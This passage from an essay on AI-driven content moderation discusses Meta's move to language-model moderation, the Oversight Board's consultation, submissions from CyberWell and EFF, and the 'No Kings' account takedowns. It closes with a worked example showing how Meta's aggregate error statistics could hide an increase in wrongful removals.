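Platforms are already handing such decisions to language models. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation, which it said would catch more violations and work in 98% of the languages used online. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. They also warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and asked for regular audits of how the models perform in practice.

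On October 1, 2026, the Board asked the public for comments on how platforms should use language models in moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks, among other things:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- when a case should go to a person
- how a model can analyse context without bias or invented claims
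- how users should be able to appeal
- how anyone should test and audit the systems

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans a report with guidance for all companies. Its questions focus more on how the system works than on how hate speech is defined. It doesn't ask whether a model should look for intent, shared code or audience understanding, though an auditor would need to know that to identify the model's mistakes.

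CyberWell's submission, the source of the juice-box example, focuses on hateful content that platforms miss. CyberWell's chief executive, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, wants platforms to move "beyond slur lists toward context-based decisions". In its summary of the submission, CyberWell (2026) recommends that platforms work with subject experts, check comments and usernames as well as posts, test models on dialect and coded language in many languages, send difficult cases to human reviewers, and publish error rates.

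Most of CyberWell's recommendations would also protect innocent speakers, and CyberWell says it wants to preserve legitimate expression. The recommendation about experts is the most open to dispute. CyberWell monitors antisemitism using the IHRA definition, so a model trained on its examples would learn that definition along with the codes. A platform could reasonably use such a group to learn what the juice box means without adopting the group's position on Israel.

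EFF had argued against wrongful removals in a July article, before the Board's request. It quoted a warning that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship" and can erase linguistic and cultural diversity. It also cited research it published in 2019 with the human rights groups Witness and Syrian Archive on how automated rules against extremist content affect the documentation of abuses. A video of an atrocity can look much the same whether a perpetrator or a witness posts it, which is a much more serious form of the problem of referential use.

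Some wrongful removals would happen under any definition of hate speech. In October 2026 Meta took down accounts linked to the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump just as nationwide demonstrations were due. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta blamed an automated action triggered mainly by a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour. The Oversight Board said that Meta's failures in politically tense periods tend to include both suppressing political speech and missing content that undermines elections.

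*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes Meta employees' fears that the company's new AI moderation tools handle nuance badly, especially outside English. It also reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise is worrying, though some of the takedowns may have been justified and the group may have become better at finding them. Meta answers with figures that combine the two kinds of failure, saying that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10 percent more violations.

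Both of Meta's claims could be true even if wrongful removals increased. Suppose that human moderators catch 200 of 260 violations and wrongly remove 40 innocent posts. Counting the 60 violations they miss, they make 100 mistakes. A system that caught 220 violations and wrongly removed 47 innocent posts would make 87 mistakes. It would match both of Meta's percentages while wrongly removing seven more posts than the human moderators.
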